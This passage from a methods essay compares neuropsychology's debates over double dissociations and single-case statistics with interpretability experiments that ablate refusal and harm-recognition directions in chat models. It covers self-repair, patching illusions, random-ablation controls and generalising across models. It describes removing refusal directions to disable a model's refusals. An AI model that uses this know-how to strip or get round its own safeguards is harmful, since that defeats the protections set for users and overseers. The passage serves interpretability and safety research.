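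If the argument is an inference to the best explanation, as Davies holds, it does not have to prove its conclusion. But it avoids circularity only if theories without modules are among the explanations considered.

Double dissociations can be useful evidence in practice. Bullinaria and Chater regard any particular double dissociation as a serious challenge to a network without modules, so researchers have to test by simulation whether the network can reproduce it. Networks with a single reading route reproduced KT's pattern, down to the types of error, but not WB's. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) also used models of spelling whose parts were not sharply separated to argue that evidence from damage can constrain such models. I think these replies answer the claim that double dissociations are useless, but researchers could still choose cases that fit their theory.

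The same danger exists with language models. Arditi and colleagues discarded candidate directions whose removal changed the model's answers to harmless requests too much. This is sensible if the goal is to disable refusal cleanly, but it means that other abilities survive partly because of the selection, so their survival is weaker evidence that refusal is separate from them. Researchers can reduce the problem by fixing the selection criteria in advance and reporting the rejected ablations.

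### Self-repair

Language models can also compensate for damage within a single run, without retraining. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model complete factual statements, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output from a different prompt. The answer often changed less than the layer's direct contribution to it would predict, because a later attention layer contributed more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally suppress the leading answer, also suppressed it less.

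Suppose one component adds 2 to the log-odds of refusing and a later one adds 1, for a total of 3. If the later component adds 2.5 when the earlier one is ablated, the total falls only to 2.5. The earlier component then seems to matter very little, although it normally supplies two-thirds of the total.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect in several model families when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete, sometimes overshot, and varied widely between prompts. Part of it occurred because a model rescales its residual stream to a standard size before producing an answer. Removing one contribution usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that is left.

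Self-repair makes it hard to interpret an ability that survives damage. OLMo could still make moral judgments after researchers removed its judgment direction, but later layers may have made up for the loss. A researcher can test this by repeating the ablation while holding later components at their original values. If judgment then fails, the model normally relies on the direction and had been compensating for its removal.

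### Activations outside their normal range

An impaired ability can also be misleading, because an ablation can impair an ability that the ablated component plays no part in. The ablation removes information and puts some other value in its place, and later layers may malfunction if they never received such a value in training.

Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt before patching. One added random noise to the model's representation of a word, and the other replaced the word with a different real one. The two methods could identify different components as important. In a test of factual recall, noise made certain feed-forward layers look more important than word swaps did. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps because the resulting inputs are more like the text the model was trained on.

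Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, instead replace a component's output with the constant that least reduces performance on the task. Replacing the output with zero removes the same information about the prompt, so any extra damage must come from the choice of zero.

The choice of replacement value does not always matter. Roll and colleagues obtained very similar symptoms when they replaced weights with their average instead of zero. The corrected ablation by Marshall and colleagues suggests that the choice may matter more for refusal.

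### Patching illusions

Patching uses values from real runs, but a patch along one direction can still act through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, with the value (5, 0) for harmful requests and (0, 0) for harmless ones. No later component uses the first coordinate, but the model would refuse if the second rose. A researcher patches from the harmful run to the harmless one along r = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful activation's projection onto r is 5 × 0.6 = 3, so the patched activation is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4). The second coordinate has risen to 2.4, so the model refuses. Projection onto r therefore distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, and patching along r causes refusal, even though harm has no influence on refusal in this model.

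Swapping the whole activation reveals the illusion, because it gives (5, 0), which leaves the second coordinate at zero and has no effect on refusal. Ablation along r can mislead in the same way, because it turns (5, 0) into (3.2, −2.4), moving the second coordinate to a value it never normally takes.

Makelov and colleagues found such a case in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, on a task of predicting which of two people a sentence would name next. They searched one feed-forward layer for a direction that would change the answer when patched. They found one, although patching the whole layer did not change the answer. Much of the direction's effect vanished when they removed the part of it that could not reach later components.

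In *A Reply to Makelov et al.*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed the diagnosis. They showed that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under this definition, and argued that the cases found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. The example with two coordinates shows that the problem can arise, but the two sides disagree about how often it does.

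Reblitz-Richardson's patches in OLMo show no clear sign of an illusion. Patching only the harm direction reproduced about a third of the full patch's effect on the refusal score, whereas in an illusion the restricted patch has a larger effect than the full one. The direction also came from average activations, not from a search for whatever changed refusal. Neither point rules out an illusion, because the measured effect could be partly real and partly illusory.

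### Why right angles do not guarantee independence

Two directions at right angles have separate scores at the layer where a researcher measures them. But later layers can combine the scores. Let h1 and h2 be an activation's scores along two such directions, and let a later component compute

y = max(0, h1 + h2 − 1)

If both scores are 1, y is 1. Removing h1 gives max(0, 0 + 1 − 1) = 0, and so does removing h2, although neither removal changes the other score.

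Suppose y is refusal, h1 represents harm and h2 represents that the user is asking for help. A researcher could ablate either direction, see refusal disappear, and call that one the refusal direction. Each ablation lowers y by 1, so the two effects add up to 2, even though y was only 1 to begin with. A mismatch like this is a sign that two signals interact. In OLMo, the effects of the moral part of a patch and the rest of it were close to additive, so an interaction this strong is unlikely there.

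The first direction can also affect the second score later in the computation. If the component writes y back along the second direction, the second score becomes h2 + y = 2. With h1 removed, it becomes 1.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of dependence in real models. They used training, rather than subtracting averages, to find directions that control refusal. Removing one of these directions stopped refusal and adding it caused refusal, with little effect on other answers. They found cones of such directions, in which any mixture of the basic directions also controlled refusal. Some of these directions were at right angles, but removing one still changed how strongly later activations pointed along another.

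They therefore proposed a stricter standard called representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged across the layers. They searched for such directions and found several that could each influence refusal. This suggests that refusal has more than one mechanism. It does not show that any of these mechanisms is independent of harm recognition, but researchers could apply the same test to a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction.

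### Artificial aphasias

In two studies from 2026, researchers searched for damage that produces a chosen symptom. One of them, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), tried to reproduce Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia in 11 models. People with Broca's aphasia speak in halting fragments, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. This distinction is one of the oldest in neuropsychology.

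The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of patients and healthy people retelling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich. They gave it an extra category for garbled machine output. The search for a lesion then had three steps:

1. Disable each attention head alone, and rank the heads by how strongly the classifier assigns the model's answer to the target syndrome.
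2. Disable heads together in that order until the classifier's probability for the syndrome exceeds 0.5.
3. Restore any heads that the lesion can do without.

The search succeeded for Broca's aphasia in 15 of 22 combinations of model and task, and for Wernicke's in 17. In the 13 combinations where both searches succeeded, the two lesions shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller one. The overlap was three times what would be expected by chance across all the pairs, and it was statistically significant in 11 of them. The successes alone therefore don't show that the models have separate circuits for grammar and meaning.

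The overlap began with the ranking, where a head that made the answer more like Broca's aphasia usually made it more like Wernicke's too (median rank correlation 0.93). One plausible reading is that the ranking mostly measured how much each head matters for coherent text, and that the final choice of heads tipped the answer toward one label or the other.

On new prompts, the lesions still damaged the models' language in general, but only 1 of 184 scored answers showed the intended syndrome. The search had found damage that produced a symptom in one answer, not a circuit for an ability.

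Roll and colleagues systematically damaged five small models, without trying to produce a syndrome, and recorded the symptoms that appeared. Damage to attention blocks produced a somewhat different mixture of symptoms from damage to feed-forward blocks, but the mixtures looked little like human aphasia. Repetitive loops appeared in 43.4% of the damaged models' outputs, compared with 10.9% of patients' responses. In a subset rated by clinicians, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did.

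Searches for refusal circuits are open to the same error. Removing a set of heads may stop refusal on the prompts used to find them only because those heads are important for following instructions or producing coherent replies. Before calling the set a refusal circuit, researchers should test how removing it affects new prompts and other abilities. If they also search for a recognition circuit, they should compare its overlap with the refusal circuit to the overlap between circuits for two unrelated abilities. Overlap above chance would not be enough to show a shared mechanism, because generally important heads will turn up in almost any search.

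### Distinct contributions without modules

The aphasia study also found evidence that the two syndromes are not interchangeable. The researchers steered intact models with the difference between patients' and healthy people's average activations. The Broca and Wernicke directions were very similar, with median cosines of 0.79 to 0.90, but steering with them had different effects on new prompts. Experts labeled 44 of 76 answers steered toward Broca's aphasia as Broca-like, compared with 13 of 77 steered toward Wernicke's. They labeled 44 of the 77 Wernicke-steered answers as Wernicke-like, compared with 9 of the 76 Broca-steered answers.

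A double dissociation can support the conclusion that two abilities have partly distinct causes, even when locality and modularity fail. If one intervention affects ability A much more than B, and another affects B much more than A, then the two abilities depend on different mixtures of the model's internal signals. In the example with two units, one ability depends on them in a ratio of 0.8 to 0.2 and the other in a ratio of 0.2 to 0.8, although neither unit is a module. The conclusion still requires that the effects hold on new prompts, that they do not come from abnormal activations, and that a single resource cannot explain them.

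Bullinaria suggests that researchers would avoid much confusion by describing what their networks do and dropping the word "module". For harm recognition and refusal, this would mean reporting how much each intervention changes both abilities, including the smaller effect. Someone building a monitor may need only the weaker conclusion, because a harm signal can remain usable after refusal fails even if the two share many components. Someone who wants to retrain refusal without affecting recognition needs to know the size of the smaller effect, because a contribution of 0.2 that has no visible effect in one test may change the result of a harder one.

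## Whether one model can support a general conclusion

An experiment that separated harm recognition from refusal in OLMo would, by itself, support a conclusion only about OLMo. To extend the result to chat models in general, a researcher has to make the universality assumption, which holds that all normal members of a population share one functional architecture. Neuropsychologists make the same assumption when they draw conclusions about the human mind from one patient, and they have argued since the 1980s about whether they should.

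### The case for studying single patients

Caramazza (1986), in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, argued for studying patients one at a time. Patients with the same diagnosis may have lost different components, and averaging their scores hides this. Suppose one patient scores 100% on task A and 0% on task B, while another does the reverse. They average 50% on each task, which looks like a moderate general impairment that neither of them has. Schwartz and Dell, in *Case series investigations in cognitive neuropsychology*, attribute this objection to averaging to Michael McCloskey and Caramazza. They also quote McCloskey later asking what averaging adds if researchers have to examine each patient's results separately anyway.

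A single patient can also refute a theory if the theory implies that the patient's pattern of abilities "could never occur", a claim by Caramazza and Coltheart that McGeer (2007) quotes in *Why neuroscience matters to cognitive neuropsychology*. KF's memory loss was such a pattern. But if people's minds are organized differently, KF's memory may have been unusual before the injury, and the old theory could still be true of most people.

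Glymour agrees with Caramazza that, if everyone has the same architecture, what matters is which patterns of deficits occur. Without that assumption, Glymour's method for finding the architecture can fail. In his example with four capacities, suppose that half of all people have an architecture in which only the first capacity can fail alone, and the other half have one in which only the fourth can. Patients will show both patterns. The method selects an architecture that permits every pattern seen so far, and the only candidate that permits both is one that nobody has, in which each capacity has its own pathway. A researcher who combined OLMo's loss of refusal with Llama's loss of judgment into one double dissociation would risk the same mistake.

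### Why one case can mislead

In *Shallow Draughts Intoxicate the Brain*, Patterson and Plaut (2009) questioned the field's reliance on single cases and dissociations. They judged that it had produced a catalogue of fascinating deficits but little understanding of how the brain works. In *Finite case series or infinite single-case studies*, Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Plaut (2011) recommended the case series instead, in which researchers give many patients the same tests, keep each patient's scores, and try to explain why the scores differ. This answers McCloskey's question, because a single patient can't show a trend across patients.

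Gary Dell, Myrna Schwartz and colleagues, for example, studied the errors that 21 people with aphasia made when naming pictures. The type of error depended largely on how severe the impairment was. Mildly impaired patients mostly substituted words with related meanings, and severely impaired ones produced many nonwords. A larger series later found patients who named poorly but produced far fewer nonwords than their severity predicted, so severity was not the whole explanation. Two patients from the extremes, one who nearly always says related words and one who mostly produces nonwords, seem to have damage to two different processes. A researcher who studied only those two could not have discovered the trend or the exceptions to it.

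A single case can also be hard to interpret because nobody knows how unusual it is. Several case series had found that patients who read invented words poorly also did poorly on other tasks involving speech sounds. Then two researchers described JH, who had the reading problem without the others. On one test, JH read 58% of the invented words correctly. Lambon Ralph and colleagues point out that in a series of 12 patients who took the same test, the best score was also 58%, and eight patients scored below 33%. So JH may have been an exception, or just a mild case.

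Differences that existed before the damage are harder still to assess. In a study of 51 people with semantic dementia, a disease that erodes knowledge of word meanings, patients who had lost more of this knowledge generally read fewer irregularly spelled words correctly. Three patients read them better than expected from this trend. Lambon Ralph and colleagues suggest that these three had relied less on meaning to read before the illness, but concede that they have no evidence of this. If they are right, the exceptions don't count against their theory, but nobody can now test how the three used to read.

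Rare patients can still matter. *On the use of different methodologies in cognitive neuropsychology* (2011) argues that some patterns are critical for testing and potentially falsifying theories. How much one patient matters depends on what the theory claims. One reliable example refutes a theory that rules out the pattern, but if the theory predicts how most patients will perform, a few exceptions may only show that it is incomplete.

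### What counts as a case in a language model

Researchers can study a language model before ablating it, which removes the problem of the unknown past. They can measure how strongly the intact model's refusals depend on its harm signal, then ablate the model and check whether that measurement predicted the result. A double dissociation between two copies of one model also requires no universality assumption if the conclusion is only about that model.

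For a broader conclusion, the researcher has to decide what to repeat.

| What the researcher repeats | What the repetition can establish |
|---|---|
| The test, with more prompts | Whether the effect holds for similar requests to the same model |
| The ablation, at more checkpoints | When the effect appeared in one training run |
| The training run, with new random starting weights | Whether the same training reliably produces the effect |
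| The whole experiment, in other model families | Whether the effect survives differences in design, data and training |

Testing more prompts cannot make up for testing too few models. Suppose the drop in refusal after an ablation varies between models with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and testing 100 prompts adds a sampling error of 5 points. Estimating the average drop across models from a single model then gives a standard error of √(15² + 5²), or 15.8 points. Testing 10,000 prompts reduces this only to 15.0 points, while testing four independently trained models on 100 prompts each reduces it to 7.9.

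There is little reason to assume that all language models share the same functional architecture. The chat models discussed here are mostly transformers, but functional architecture also depends on training. Even copies of one base model can differ. Labunets varied the first words of the refusals used in training, and this changed how much refusal a single ablation removed. McGeer draws on developmental disorders to argue that behavior can make a mind look modular and conceal both how it developed and how it is organized. Two models that refuse the same requests could likewise do so by different mechanisms.

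### Choosing the cleanest ablation

The more ablations a researcher tries, the more chance results there will be to choose from, as with Plunkett and Bandelow's thousands of damaged networks. Suppose a researcher ablates each of the 1,024 attention heads in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, looking for heads whose removal lowers refusal but spares recognition. If each head has a 1% chance of meeting the criterion by luck, about ten will. If the heads' results are independent, the chance that none will is about 0.003%. A search for the opposite pattern, with the same error rate, would yield about ten more. Pairing each head in the first group with each in the second gives roughly 100 apparent double dissociations by luck alone.

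Selecting the head with the largest measured effect also exaggerates the size of that effect. If no head has a real effect, but sampling error in the measured change has a standard deviation of 5 points, the largest measured drop among 1,024 heads will typically be about 16 points. On new prompts, the same head's expected drop is zero.

Researchers can therefore choose heads using one set of prompts and test them on another. If the ten heads that passed by chance each have a 1% chance of passing again, the expected number that pass both tests is about 0.1. But this corrects only for luck in the choice of prompts. A head that helps the model produce answers in a particular format may pass both tests if both use that format, even though it has no special role in refusal.

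Controls with other kinds of damage help with this problem only if they are chosen by the same kind of search. The best of 1,024 heads will usually score higher than one chosen at random. A fairer comparison is with the best head from an equally long search for an unrelated ability, such as answering questions about sport.

Preregistration means publishing the plan before running the experiment. Here the plan should specify the models, the layers to search, the criterion and the number of ablations. Without the number of ablations, readers can't calculate how many positive results to expect by chance. Researchers should also develop the method on one model and then apply it unchanged to another. Otherwise they can pick the model with the cleanest result, just as they can pick the attention head with the cleanest result.

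### Random ablations as a control group

After choosing an ablation, the researcher still has to decide whether its effect is unusual. Neuropsychologists face this problem when they compare one patient with a few healthy people, and John Crawford and collaborators developed a test for it:

t = (x − mean) / (s√((n + 1)/n))

Here x is the patient's score, n is the number of controls, and mean and s are the average and standard deviation of the controls' scores. The square root allows for uncertainty in the average. A new score varies around the true average with variance s², and the estimated average has variance s²/n, which add up to s²(n + 1)/n. The researcher compares t with a t distribution that has n − 1 degrees of freedom, which also allows for uncertainty in s.

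In a language model, x can be the score after the chosen ablation, and the controls can be scores after random ablations. Suppose judgment accuracy after ten random ablations averages 74%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and is 68% after ablation of the refusal direction. Then

t = (68 − 74) / (2 × √1.1) = −2.86

With 9 degrees of freedom, a result at least this extreme in either direction has a probability of about 2%. Treating the average and the standard deviation as exact would give a score of −3 and a probability of 0.3%.

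The table shows how far a score must be from the controls' average to reach the usual 5% level.

| Number of random ablations | Distance needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.04 |
| 10 | 2.37 |
| 20 | 2.14 |
| 100 | 1.99 |

The random ablations also have to do some damage. In Reblitz-Richardson's cross-ablation of OLMo, removing any of five random directions left refusal at exactly 62%, so the standard deviation is zero and the formula can't be used. Bates and colleagues describe the same problem with healthy controls who score near 100%, because their scores vary too little to show what moderate damage does to each task. They recommend comparing patients with a broad group of other patients. For a language model, the comparison group would be a set of ablations that disturb the activations about as much as the chosen one, including some that remove directions for unrelated concepts.

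The test can miss real effects even with many controls. McIntosh (2021), in *The problem of power in single-case neuropsychology*, warns that researchers have paid far less attention to such misses than to false alarms. If a kind of damage lowers scores by 2 standard deviations on average, and scores after the damage vary as much as the controls' do, the test would detect the deficit only about half the time, even with an unlimited number of controls. In a language model, part of that variation comes from the choice of prompts, so testing more prompts reduces it.

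A significant result shows that the chosen ablation is unusual among ablations of this model. Adding more random ablations strengthens that conclusion but provides no evidence about other models, because every ablation is made to the same model.

### When two scores normally move together

A strong correlation between two scores makes large gaps between them rare. Among 157 patients in Bates and colleagues' study, scores for naming objects and naming actions correlated at 0.84. Only 20 patients were above average on one task and below average on the other, compared with about 79 expected if the scores had been independent. None were at least one standard deviation above average on one task and at least one below on the other, compared with an expected nine or ten.

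For two scores in standard deviation units with correlation r, the gap between them has a standard deviation of

√(2 − 2r)

Suppose an ablation leaves refusal 1 standard deviation below the average for random ablations and judgment 2.5 below, a gap of 1.5. If the two scores are uncorrelated across random ablations, the gap's standard deviation is 1.41, and about 29% of random ablations produce a gap at least this large in either direction. If the correlation is 0.84, the standard deviation is 0.57, and fewer than 1% do. These figures assume normally distributed scores and a known correlation.

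Refusal and judgment will probably correlate across random ablations, because severe damage to a model tends to impair both. Measuring the correlation precisely takes many ablations. An observed correlation of 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval of −0.16 to 0.99 with five ablations, and 0.77 to 0.89 with 100.

A low correlation can also mislead. Bates and colleagues warn that unreliable tests lower the correlation and produce false dissociations, because random errors push two scores apart. Small prompt sets, such as the Gemma study's 10 to 20 prompts per condition, are particularly prone to this. Researchers can check reliability by splitting a larger set of prompts in half and seeing whether the same ablations produce the same gaps in both halves.

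### Claims that need one model and claims that need many

If one chat model loses refusal but keeps recognizing harm, and the result survives the objections about shared resources and abnormal activations, then the two abilities can have at least partly separate mechanisms. That would refute the claim that they always share a single mechanism, but it would not show that separate mechanisms are universal or even common in language models. *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* makes the same point about what a single strong dissociation can prove in patients.

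Claims about most chat models need a sample of models. Even if every model in the sample shows the same pattern, exceptions may be common outside it. If a fraction f of all models are exceptions, the chance that a random sample of n models contains none is (1 − f)ⁿ. Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controlled refusal in all 13 models they tested. If those were 13 random draws, about 21% of all models could be exceptions and the sample would still have a 5% chance of containing none. The 13 models came from five families, and if each family counts as one draw, the figure rises to about 45%. Neither calculation is exact, because researchers choose models that are available and popular, and developers often use similar data and training methods.

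Claims about what causes the separation also need several models. To show that a certain kind of safety training separates refusal from recognition, researchers would have to train several copies with it and several without it, then run the same ablations on all of them.

A developer who wants to monitor one model for harmful requests does not need a general conclusion, because only that model's harm signal matters. But further training may change how the model works, so the developer should repeat the test on each new version.
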